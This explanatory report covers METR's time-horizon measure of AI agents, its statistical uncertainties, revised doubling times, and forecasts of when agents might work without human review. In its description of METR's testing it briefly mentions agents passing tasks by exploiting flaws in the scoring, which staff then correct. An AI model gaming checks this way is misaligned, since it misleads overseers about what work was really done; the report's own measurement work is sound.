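# Forecasting unsupervised deployment of AI agents from trends in task length and success rate

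## What is a time horizon, and what counts as unsupervised deployment?

An AI agent is a language model with software that lets it act on a computer, for example by running commands or editing files. The agent chooses an action, reads the result and repeats this until it submits an answer or reaches a limit on time or computation.

Since 2025, forecasters have had a measure of how long a task AI agents can complete, called the time horizon, and it has grown roughly exponentially. A forecaster can extend that growth to tasks of a week or a month and conclude that people will by then let agents do such tasks without anyone checking the work. Whether that conclusion is sound depends on what the time horizon measures and what "without anyone checking" means in practice.

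### How METR times people and tests agents

The measure comes from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Its researchers wanted one scale for models as far apart as GPT-2, a text generator from 2019, and the agents of 2025. The tasks in an ordinary benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) tend to be similar in difficulty, so early models fail nearly all of them, later models pass nearly all of them, and the benchmark can't measure further progress. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) therefore collected tasks of very different difficulty and graded each one by its human task time, which is how long a skilled person without prior context takes to complete it.

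An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured by how long the task takes a human, at which METR predicts the agent will succeed half the time. Its 80% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted success rate is 80%.

The original collection held 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Picking out the shell script from four file names takes a person about 3 seconds, and looking up a simple fact on Wikipedia takes a minute. Repairing the input files of a molecular simulation takes 9 minutes. Writing a script that converts data from one format to another, with the rules given only through examples, takes 56 minutes. One of the longest tasks, speeding up a program that tests trading strategies, takes 8 hours.

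In the AXRP podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, Rein, who co-wrote the paper, explains why the team graded tasks by time. Models could already answer olympiad mathematics questions that very few people can answer, yet they often failed at errands only slightly harder than booking a flight. The expertise a task demands was therefore a poor guide to whether an agent could complete it. Rein's tentative intuition is that time more closely reflects the number of actions a task requires.

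METR timed paid professionals who had about five years of relevant experience on average. They worked in the same computing environment as the agents while METR recorded their screens, and they earned bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than others. METR's own staff did the tasks that take under a minute. When several people succeed at a task, METR uses the geometric mean of their times so that one very slow person does not dominate the result. If three people take 1 hour, 1 hour and 8 hours, the geometric mean is 2 hours, while the ordinary average is 3 hours 20 minutes.

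Failed human attempts do not count towards the measured time for a task. Kwa and colleagues judged that many people had failed for reasons that don't apply to agents, such as boredom, or because the pay scheme made it worthwhile to give up early and start another task. Leaving out these failures probably makes hard tasks look shorter than they are, and so makes agents look weaker. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026) recalculated the horizons with the failures included, and they rose by 28–47%.

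There are also few human timings. METR later enlarged the suite to 228 tasks, and *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) puts the typical number of human attempts at about four per task. METR had no usable timing for 29% of the tasks and relied on an expert's estimate instead.

The agents receive the same instructions and tools as the people. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, each agent attempts each task in six independent runs. Nobody helps the agent during a run, and a program scores the answer as a success or a failure. If a task has a graded score, METR sets the pass mark at human performance. Staff also look for runs where the agent passed by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, and they correct those scores.

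METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November. It adds tasks that should take people far longer than the earlier ones, along with more open-ended tasks (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026).

### The success curve

After the runs METR has, for each agent, a success rate on every task and a human task time to set beside it. It fits a curve to these points. This success curve gives the agent's probability of success, p, as a function of human task time, t:

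log(p / (1 − p)) = a − b · log₂(t)

The left side is the log-odds of success, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the chance of success to the chance of failure. On the right, t is the task length in minutes, a is the log-odds on a one-minute task, and b is how much the log-odds fall each time the task length doubles. METR estimates a and b separately for each agent by choosing the values that make the observed successes and failures most probable.

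The formula gives both horizons. At a success rate of 50%, the odds are even and the log-odds are 0, so the 50% horizon is 2^(a/b). At 80%, the odds are 4 to 1 and the log-odds are 1.386, so the 80% horizon is 2^((a − 1.386)/b). The horizon ratio is the 50% horizon divided by the 80% horizon, which equals 2^(1.386/b). It depends only on b, and a steeper curve puts the two horizons closer together.

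For a hypothetical agent with a = 4.158 and b = 0.693, the odds of success halve each time human task time doubles, because 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2.

| Human task time | Log-odds of success | Odds | Probability of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 2.77 | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| 8 minutes | 2.08 | 8 to 1 | 89% |
| 16 minutes | 1.39 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 32 minutes | 0.69 | 2 to 1 | 67% |
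| 64 minutes | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 128 minutes | −0.69 | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| 256 minutes | −1.39 | 1 to 4 | 20% |

The agent's 50% horizon is 64 minutes and its 80% horizon is 16 minutes. Its horizon ratio is therefore 4, at the lower end of the range that Kwa and colleagues found in real agents. In a research note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) writes the same curve with natural logarithms. The slope of that version, β, equals b divided by 0.693, so the invented agent has a β of 1.

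Two numbers determine the whole curve, so the 80% horizon is not a separate measurement. The same METR note demonstrates the consequence with Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in early 2026. The researcher changed the model's results so that it succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. The changed results were strictly better than the real ones, yet the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon almost doubled, to over 2 hours. This happened because removing the failures on short tasks made the best-fitting curve much steeper.

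The formula also assumes that every doubling of task time adds the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian dropped that assumption and estimated the relationship from the data. They found that difficulty for AI barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human task time, so moving from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

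The formula can be used with any success rate. At 99%, the invented agent's horizon is about 39 seconds, but no existing task suite could confirm such a figure for a real agent. In a January note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) estimates that measuring 99% horizons would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths, with faults in far fewer than 1% of them.

A 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and the agent's chance of success can vary widely from one task to another. METR reports that GPT-5, an OpenAI model, has a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, the GPT-5 agent succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A person who could tell in advance which tasks the agent always gets right could stop checking those long before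 its average success rate looked good enough.

### Human task time, run time and the interval between checks

A report that an agent "worked for hours" can refer to human task time or to run time. Human task time measures a task's difficulty and does not depend on the agent's speed. Run time is how long the agent itself works on a task. METR says that a time horizon is not the length of time an agent can act autonomously. On tasks that they complete, agents are typically several times faster than people, largely because they take fewer actions and often write in one go what a person would write in several attempts. METR does not publish exact run times because they vary greatly with the provider and the setup.

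An agent can also run for a long time on easy work. METR treats a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since many people could divide the problems among themselves. An agent might spend days on these problems and show only that it can do one-hour tasks. A developer's announcement that its agent ran for thirty hours therefore gives no information by itself about the agent's time horizon.

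The interval between human checks is how long the work goes on before a person looks at it, and the agent's user chooses it. Suppose a task would take a skilled person six hours and an agent finishes it in one. If a supervisor checks every ten minutes, the agent does about an hour's worth of human labour between checks. A supervisor who reads only the finished result checks once, after an hour. Another might give the agent one such task every morning and read all the results on Friday afternoon. The interval is then several days, although each task would take a person only six hours.

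METR's benchmark runs contain no exchanges with a person, so a time horizon doesn't directly show how long an agent can safely work without human input. In a January note, METR considers an agent with a three-year horizon. The agent might be able to do a three-year project as a person would, with ordinary feedback from a manager, or it might be able to do the whole project with no feedback. METR concludes that there is no right answer, because no task in the suite involves that kind of interaction.

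### Which work a horizon covers

METR measures time horizons on tasks that come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that an agent can do everything a person can do in two hours. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. Its tasks also come with clear instructions and a program that can score the answer, whereas most jobs involve other people and standards of success that no program can apply.

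Time horizons are based on how long tasks take people who are new to them, whom METR compares to a new hire or a freelance contractor. Kwa and colleagues had both outside contractors and the repository's maintainers work on several real issues from one of METR's own code repositories, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. One issue required simple comments in ten files. A maintainer needed about five minutes and a contractor 93, and the three AI models the researchers tried never completed it in about thirty runs. Judged by the maintainer's time, the task should have been easy for these models, so the contractor's time was a better guide to their performance. An employee who knows the project may finish a contractor's eight-hour task in a morning, so an eight-hour horizon does not amount to a day of that employee's work.

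### What counts as unsupervised

Review means a person's check of an agent's work, either during the run or before the result takes effect. The amount of review depends on how people use the agent, so it can differ greatly between two offices that use the same one. The table below shows the possibilities for an agent that repairs faults in a shop's website.

| What the person does | In the case of the website | What takes effect without review |
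|---|---|---|
| Approves each step | A developer confirms every command before the agent runs it | Nothing |
| Watches and interrupts | The developer follows the run and stops the agent when something looks wrong | Any step that the developer does not stop in time |
| Inspects only the result | The developer reads the finished repair before it goes live | Side effects of the run that the finished repair does not show |
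| Samples results | The developer reads one repair in ten, and the others go live directly | Nine repairs in ten |
| Checks nothing | Every repair goes live directly | Everything |

Unsupervised deployment means using an agent for real work whose results take effect without review. If the developer checks nothing, all of the agent's work is unsupervised. A developer who reads only one repair in ten leaves the other nine unsupervised. A developer who inspects every result is still supervising the agent, even if nobody saw how the agent produced them.

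Review requires a person, so automated tests and inspection by a second AI model do not count. A company can use both and still deploy an agent unsupervised. An audit three months later does not count either, because the results have already taken effect. A developer who approves every command without reading it is not reviewing the work, even if the log records each approval. METR's benchmark runs are not unsupervised deployment because, although the agent works alone, nothing in the world depends on its answer.

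The definition sets no minimum task length. An agent that sorts incoming email without anyone reviewing the results is already an unsupervised deployment, even though each task takes a person only a few seconds. A forecast therefore has to state how long the tasks it covers take a person, and preferably also the kind of work and the share of results that nobody reviews. Otherwise its date could be right for some tasks and wrong by years for others.

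### From a benchmark to a forecast

Forecasting unsupervised deployment from time horizons requires linking the benchmark horizon to success on real work, that success to a decision to stop reviewing the agent's output, and that decision to what users do in practice.

The forecaster starts with the benchmark horizon and projects it forward using a doubling time, the calendar time in which the horizon of the best available agents doubles (about seven months in the original study). To predict success on real work, the forecaster also needs an estimate of the real-work gap, the factor by which an agent's horizon on benchmark tasks exceeds its horizon on tasks from actual jobs. A person or organisation must then decide that the agent succeeds often enough to go without review. A 50% horizon is not enough to make that decision, and METR warns that some tasks are worth automating only at success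 rates of 98% or more. Finally, people must act on the decision and let results take effect without anyone looking at them.

A forecast of unsupervised deployment based on benchmark trends can go wrong at each step. The benchmark trend may change, and agents that do well on the benchmark may do worse on the job. People may keep reviewing agents' work after review is no longer needed, or stop too early. Staff may also not follow their organisation's decisions about review.

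## How fast have time horizons grown, and how well are they measured?

METR first published estimates of the best agents' time horizon and its doubling time in March 2025, and has since revised both. The revisions and two outside reanalyses suggest that the doubling time is more certain than the horizon, provided the forecaster states which years it covers.

### The first estimate, March 2025

METR plots the 50% horizon of each model against the date of its release. The vertical scale is logarithmic, so every doubling takes up the same height, and growth by a constant factor appears as a straight line:

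log₂(H) = log₂(H₀) + (T − T₀) / D

H is the horizon at date T, H₀ is the horizon at a starting date T₀, and D is the doubling time. H₀ sets the level of the line and D sets its slope. METR fits the line only to frontier models, those among the most capable when they came out.

The first version of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) gave a doubling time of about seven months for 50% time horizons from 2019 to 2025. The 80% horizons were about a fifth as long and followed a similar trend. With the shortest tasks excluded, the growth rate for 2023 to 2025 was within 11% of the rate for the whole period, so there was little sign of acceleration at that time. METR reports that exponential growth fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than linear growth did.

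According to *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, by the journalist Timothy Lee (2026), GPT-2 could do tasks that take a programmer about 2 seconds, and GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, could do tasks of about 30 seconds. GPT-4 reached 4 minutes in March 2023. OpenAI's first "reasoning" model, o1, reached 40 minutes in December 2024, and GPT-5 reached about 3 hours in August 2025. Task length grew by a factor of about 5,400 from GPT-2 to GPT-5, or a little over 12 doublings in about six and a half years.

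### The January 2026 revision

By late 2025 the best agents could do most of METR's tasks, and only 14 of the 170 took people 8 hours or more. In January 2026 METR published new estimates from an enlarged suite of 228 tasks, 31 of which took people that long. It had added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, mostly because the instructions had confused people, the scoring contained errors or agents could pass without doing the work.

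METR then recalculated the horizons of 14 models. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, although METR had to keep its old estimates for models from before 2023. More recent growth looked faster than it had before the recalculation.

| Period | Doubling time, old suite | Doubling time, new suite |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (95% interval 129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
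| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The new tasks lowered the measured horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's from 2.3 hours to 3.6 hours, although the models themselves had not changed. Lower horizons for the older models and higher ones for the newer models made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty and so reflect a slightly different trend. It also changed the software that runs the agents, but judged that this explained only a small part of the difference.

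The choice of tasks shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 by about a fifth. The choice of period matters more, because the doubling time measured from 2024 is less than half that measured from 2019.

A few weeks later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, and METR estimated its 50% horizon at about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 95% interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. The table lists some of METR's January figures, followed by this estimate.

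| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Upper limit divided by lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes | 4.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes | 3.3 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes | 2.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours | 4.1 |
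| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | 12 |

METR calculates its 95% intervals by repeatedly drawing random samples of its task families, tasks and runs and refitting the success curve to each sample. Each interval covers the middle 95% of the resulting horizons. A wide interval means that the estimated horizon depends heavily on which tasks are in the suite. In its note on the measure's limitations, METR stresses that it means these intervals literally.

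### The November 2026 update

Kinniment and colleagues' update of 20 November includes tasks far longer than any in the January suite. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports, citing the news site The Information, that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The doubling time is about 3.6 months. Newsroom America, summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially, though agents do worse on tasks that require judgment.

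METR's original paper reported that time horizons doubled every seven months, but both articles describe the original chart as showing a doubling every four months. The four-month figure matches the trend since 2023 on the January suite, so a reader who takes it as the original rate will conclude that little has changed.

The new figures fit the earlier ones reasonably well. The doubling time of 110 days lies between the January estimates for the periods since 2023 and since 2024. At that rate, the horizon would grow from Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February 2026 to 40 hours by around August. This comparison is rough because the 12-hour and 40-hour horizons come from different sets of tasks.

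Faisal gives no interval for the working-week figure. The longer tasks should help set an upper bound on it, which the January suite could no longer do for the best models. But the human times for these tasks are again estimates, according to Newsroom America, and Kinniment and colleagues describe the capabilities they study as "getting harder to measure" in their title.

### Why long horizons are uncertain

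To estimate an agent's 50% horizon, METR needs shorter tasks that the agent usually completes and longer tasks that it usually fails. The January suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours and few longer than 12. For an agent with a 12-hour horizon, it therefore provides little evidence of where the success rate falls below 50%.

Lee contrasts this with MMLU, a general knowledge test on which leading models' scores have clustered between 88% and 93% since 2024. About 6.5% of its questions contain errors, so scores can hardly go higher. A time horizon has no maximum, so the estimate can keep rising even when an agent completes nearly all the longest tasks, but the interval around it becomes much wider.

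A single task can then change the result considerably. Joel Becker, a METR researcher, told Lee that adding or removing one task might have moved Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. (METR's first estimate was higher than 12 hours because of a mistake in its fitting procedure, which it corrected in March 2026. The correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%.)

METR's March research note gives an example of this sensitivity, in which a few tasks greatly changed the estimate for an agent near the top of the suite's range. About 15% of the tasks are public, so a developer could in principle have trained a model on them. When the researcher used only the private tasks, the horizons of most models changed by 5–10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the fall came from excluding a handful of machine-learning research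 tasks. On four of these, Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86–100% of its runs, compared with 0–50% for Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and the researcher treated the scores as legitimate.

The human times for the longest tasks are also mostly estimates. Only 5 of the 31 tasks listed at 8 hours or more have times measured from people completing them. For tasks with both estimated and measured times, the March note finds that 80% of the estimates are within a factor of 4 of the measured time. At that level of error, a task listed at 20 hours could take anywhere from 5 to 80 hours.

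Errors in experts' estimates of task length probably make the longest listed times too high on average. If experts estimate the length of many tasks that really take 8 hours, some estimates will be 4 hours and others 16 or more, and the tasks with the highest estimates will end up among the longest in the suite. The horizons of agents that complete those tasks are therefore probably too high as well.

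The researcher estimated the size of this effect by adding more random error to the task times, measuring how the horizons changed, and extrapolating back to zero error. This lowered the estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes on the full suite, and to 5 hours 20 minutes on the private tasks. The method is very uncertain, and the researcher could not rule out any reduction between zero and 60%. A simpler check, which counted every task longer than 8 hours as 8 hours, lowered the horizons of recent models by 10–15%.

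Fitting other reasonable curves to task time and success lowers recent 50% horizons by up to 35%. Counting failed human attempts raises the horizons, but most of these corrections lower them, so 12 hours is more likely to be too high than too low for work like that in METR's suite.

METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, to its chart on 8 May 2026. It warned beside the chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing suite. Until the November update, forecasters could tell that the best agents had probably passed 16 hours, but not by how much.

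Longer tasks are the obvious remedy, but timing people on them is expensive. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Lee doubts that many experienced programmers would take such work, since some would have to leave their jobs to do it.

### Is each doubling an equal gain?

A straight line on METR's chart suggests that agents gain the same amount of ability each time the horizon doubles. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested this with METR's public results for 26 AI models on the 228 tasks.

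Nguyen and Fithian used item-response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each question's difficulty and each student's ability together from the pattern of right and wrong answers. They treated the tasks as the questions and the AI models as the students. To relate difficulty to human task time, they replaced METR's straight line with a flexible curve, the same for all 26 models.

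To check that the flexible curve was not just fitting noise, the researchers divided the 79 families of related tasks into five groups. They fitted the curve to four groups, predicted the results for the fifth, and repeated this so that each group was predicted once. The flexible curve predicted better than the straight line on all 12 measures of accuracy.

The curve is close to straight except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it is flat and a small gain in ability lengthens the horizon by a large factor. When the horizons of GPT-4-era models rose from 4 minutes to 15, the models' chances of success changed little on tasks of any length. The new estimates for some of these models fall outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest models, the flexible curve and the straight line nearly coincide, so the flat range does not make today's horizon estimates wrong.

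Nguyen and Fithian also plotted their estimates of ability without converting them into minutes. After rescaling, these were almost identical to METR's published horizons (R² = 0.996, where 1 is a perfect match). METR's chart may therefore be a good record of how ability has grown even where the minutes on its axis are wrong. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth.

Their main warning for a forecast is that difficulty may not keep rising steadily with human task time beyond 30 hours, outside the suite's range. If difficulty is flat again between a week and a month, the horizon could grow quickly through that range with little added ability. If difficulty rises steeply there, the horizon could stall even while ability keeps growing at its usual pace. METR's November tasks extend into this range, so it would be worth repeating the same check on them.

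### Why the slope is better known than the level

METR treats the time humans take on each task as exactly known. In a November 2026 robustness check posted on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler dropped that assumption and carried the uncertainty in those times through to the time horizons and their doubling time.

The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons changed much more. ErnestScribbler considered what would happen if METR's contractors were generally slower or faster than the people a forecaster has in mind, by as much as one person's time typically differs from another's. This systematic error would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Random uncertainty in the human times widens the intervals by only 14%.

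An error that scales every task's length by the same factor changes the horizons but not their growth rate. If every task took people twice as long as METR recorded, GPT-4's horizon would be 7 minutes instead of 3.5, and Claude Opus 4.5's would be 10 hours 40 minutes instead of 5 hours 20 minutes. The second would still be about 91 times the first, or 6.5 doublings, so the time per doubling would be the same.

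An error that affects only the newest models changes the slope because it moves one end of the trend line, but the effect over several years is modest. Between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6, the horizon doubled about 7.7 times in 35 months, once every 4.5 months. If Opus 4.6's horizon was really 7 hours 38 minutes, it doubled 7 times, once every 5 months.

Over a short period, the same error can make growth appear to accelerate. Cotra puts the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at about 5 hours, and Anthropic released Opus 4.6 two and a half months later. A horizon of 12 hours for Opus 4.6 implies a doubling every two months, while 7 hours 38 minutes implies one every four. In April, Lee could not tell whether the recent acceleration was real. A forecaster should not calculate a doubling time from two consecutive models.

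ErnestScribbler could not test for one possible error in the human times. If METR gave its harder tasks to more capable people, the recorded times for long tasks are too short compared with those for short tasks. Correcting them would raise the horizons of recent models more than those of older ones, so the true doubling time would be shorter than METR's estimate. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check this.

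On the trend line, the time needed to reach a horizon H is D · log₂(H / H₀), where D is the doubling time and H₀ is the current horizon. An error in H₀ adds or removes a fixed number of doublings, such as 1.2 for an error of a factor of 2.3, however distant the target is. The effect of an error in D is proportional to the number of doublings remaining.

The next table starts from a horizon of 40 hours, about the level reported in November 2026. For four of the doubling times above, it shows how many months the horizon would take to reach 160 hours (a working month) and 2,000 hours (a working year).

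| | 89 days | 110 days | 131 days | 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months to reach 160 hours (2 doublings) | 6 | 7 | 9 | 13 |
| Months to reach 2,000 hours (5.6 doublings) | 17 | 20 | 24 | 36 |
| Months earlier or later if the level is wrong by a factor of 2.3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 8 |

If the time horizon doubles every 110 days, a 10% error in that doubling time moves the forecast date for 160-hour tasks by less than a month. The error in the horizon's level moves it by four months, so the level matters more for tasks this close to the present horizon. For 2,000-hour tasks, a 10% error in the doubling time moves the date by only about two months, but using the doubling time since 2019 instead of the one since 2024 makes the date 19 months later. Timing people more accurately would not settle which of those two rates will continue.

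## Have extrapolations of the trend come true, and what could bend it?

Several dated forecasts are now old enough to compare with later measurements. Kwa and colleagues made one in METR's original paper, and Cotra made two in early 2026. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of AI progress up to the end of 2027, with a graph of the 80% horizon.

| Forecast | Success rate | Forecast horizon | Horizon since reported | Error |
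|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues, 2025 | 50% | About 7 hours in November 2026 (implied) | About 40 hours | Too low by a factor of 6 |
| Cotra, January 2026 | 50% | 24 hours at the end of 2026 | About 40 hours in November | Too low by a factor of about 2 |
| Cotra, March 2026 | 50% | Over 100 hours at the end of 2026 | About 40 hours in November | So far too high by a factor of 2 or more |
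| *AI 2027*, published graph | 80% | 4 hours at the end of 2025 | 55 minutes | Too high by a factor of 4 |

Extrapolations of the long-run trend in the 50% horizon were too low, and both forecasts that assumed a much faster rise have so far been too high.

### Month-long tasks and the end of 2026

Kwa and colleagues estimated when agents would complete month-long software tasks (167 working hours) with a 50% success rate. They chose that length partly because new employees need roughly a month to learn a job and become useful, so an agent with a one-month horizon might pick up the context that METR's tasks leave out. Their central estimate was mid-2029, with an 80% interval from mid-2028 to mid-2030. If task length followed the faster trend of 2024–2025, the date would probably fall in 2027 or even late 2026. They had little confidence in that trend, which rested on seven models.

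The forecast date is still too far off to score, but progress towards it can be checked. If the horizon doubles every 207 days, as estimated, and reaches 167 hours (a month of work) in mid-2029, it would be about 7 hours in November 2026. Faisal reports a horizon of about a working week. At the reported doubling time of 3.6 months, the horizon would reach a month in July 2027. Even if growth immediately slowed to a doubling every 207 days, it would reach a month around January 2028, before the forecast interval begins.

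If the reported level is too high by a factor of 2.3, a possibility ErnestScribbler considered, the July date moves to November 2027, well over a year before the central estimate. Kwa and colleagues had warned that their interval did not account for future changes in the trend, which they considered one of the two main sources of uncertainty.

Cotra's January forecast started from the same long-run trend, which implied a horizon of a little under 20 hours by the end of 2026. She raised her median to 24 hours because growth might have quickened, and put her 20th and 80th percentiles at about 15 and 40 hours. Seven weeks later she called the forecast much too conservative. Claude Opus 4.6 had come out with a horizon of about 12 hours and had solved, at least once, 14 of the 19 software engineering tasks longer than 8 hours. She guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours in the ten months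 left in the year.

At the reported rate, a 40-hour horizon on 20 November would grow to about 52 hours by 31 December. That is above Cotra's January 80th percentile and about half her March figure. METR may still measure a longer horizon in a model released before the year ends. The March revision relied heavily on one model near the top of the suite's range, although Cotra did not take the 12-hour figure literally.

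### The 80% horizon in *AI 2027*

The *AI 2027* graph showed the 80% horizon growing faster than exponentially. When METR measured GPT-5 in August 2025, tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, that the model's 80% horizon was 25 minutes. Another user replied that the graph showed 4 hours for the end of the year and doubted that any model would reach that. The doubt was justified, as GPT-5.2, released by OpenAI in December, had an 80% horizon of 55 minutes.

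*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), written by two of the scenario's co-authors, expresses each result as a pace, where 1 means that reality moved as fast as the scenario. The 80% horizon had moved at 0.66 times the pace of the published graph, so progress that the graph showed in six months took about nine. The shortfall looks smaller as a pace than in hours of task length, because a horizon that doubles ever faster gains most of its length at the end.

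Lifland and Kokotajlo also found that the graph was wrong because it did not match the model behind the forecast. Actual progress was 1.04 times the pace of a central path from that model. The model therefore did well, at least for its first nine months, but readers in April 2025 had to rely on the graph, which was too high.

Most of the scenario's other numerical predictions also had progress happening too fast. Across all of them, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that real progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace. They raised that estimate to about 75% in July 2026 as more data came in.

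### How the AI Futures Project moved its dates

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, revised its forecasts three times in 2026. Until November, its main milestone was the "Automated Coder", reached when a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both had assumed that time horizons were doubling every 5.5 months, which proved too slow. After METR's January revision and several new models, Kokotajlo shortened the doubling time to 4 months and Lifland to 4.5.

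Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That makes the target 1.6 doublings closer, which brings the forecast forward by about six months if the horizon doubles every four months. A good part of his revision therefore came from his judgment of what an AI with a given horizon can do, which measuring horizons can't establish.

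By August the group no longer relied mainly on time horizons. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon does. They gave most weight to estimates of how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies, and some weight to revenue. Kokotajlo's median moved to November 2027 and Lifland's to January 2030, with Lifland's 80% interval running from June 2027 to October 2070.

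The November revision used a more demanding milestone: when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expect this in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. Their main reason was METR's finding that AI was already speeding up research at Anthropic. Under the most aggressive of their August models, a speed-up of that size by November had less than a 4% chance.

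None of the dates for these milestones has passed, so only the forecasts' inputs can be checked. In 2026, the inputs for the doubling time and AI's contribution to research were too low, after the 2025 graph had been too high.

### Three curves through the same points

A forecaster who extends the trend has to choose its shape. On an exponential curve, every doubling takes the same time. On a faster-than-exponential curve, each doubling takes less time than the one before. On a levelling-off curve, growth looks exponential at first and then slows as the horizon approaches a ceiling.

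The differences matter most for distant targets. Suppose the first doubling takes 110 days and each later one takes 10% less time, so that the second takes 99 days and the third 89. Infinitely many doublings would then take 110 / (1 − 0.9) = 1,100 days, so the horizon would become infinite after about three years. Kwa and colleagues note that an artificial general intelligence could have an infinite horizon, since it might be able to do tasks of any length.

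A common curve that levels off is the logistic, in which the growth rate falls in proportion to the share of the ceiling the horizon has reached. In the next table, every curve starts at 40 hours with the same initial growth rate, apart from the stepwise shortening in the first row. The ceilings are hypothetical.

| Shape of growth | Months to reach 160 hours | Months to reach 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
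| Each doubling takes 10% less time | 7 | 16 |
| Exponential | 7 | 20 |
| Logistic with a ceiling of 4,000 hours | 7 | 24 |
| Logistic with a ceiling of 400 hours | 8 | Never |

The exponential curve reaches 160 hours in late June 2027, when the other curves lie between 137 and 174 hours. METR's estimates, with intervals as wide as a factor of 12, are far too uncertain to tell these apart. The choice of curve therefore has little effect on a forecast of month-long tasks, but it determines whether the forecast puts year-long tasks in early 2028, in late 2028 or never.

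Past data help only a little in predicting whether the trend will bend. METR fitted an exponential curve and a hyperbolic curve, which reaches infinity at a finite date, to the models released up to March 2025, and the exponential fitted much better. METR rejects a logistic curve, which levels off at a ceiling, because growth has shown no sign of slowing. It adds that the early part of a logistic curve looks exponential, so small differences in the data can produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

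The doubling time has since shortened. Growth may be accelerating continuously, or it may have changed once, around 2024, from one steady rate to a faster one. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025, which looks like continuous acceleration. But METR's January suite gave 89 days for the period since 2024, and the November figure of about 110 days is no shorter. That favours a single change, although the two figures come from different sets of tasks.

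Cotra gives a reason to expect acceleration that does not depend on fitting curves. A one-hour debugging job is almost impossible to divide among people, because each action depends on everything before it. A month-long project is fairly easy to divide, and a project of several years nearly always consists of shorter pieces. If long projects are only collections of pieces lasting a week or two, agents that can reliably do 80-hour tasks could work on projects of any size, with some agents managing others. The horizon would then rise very steeply after 80 hours, even if the agents' ability improved little.

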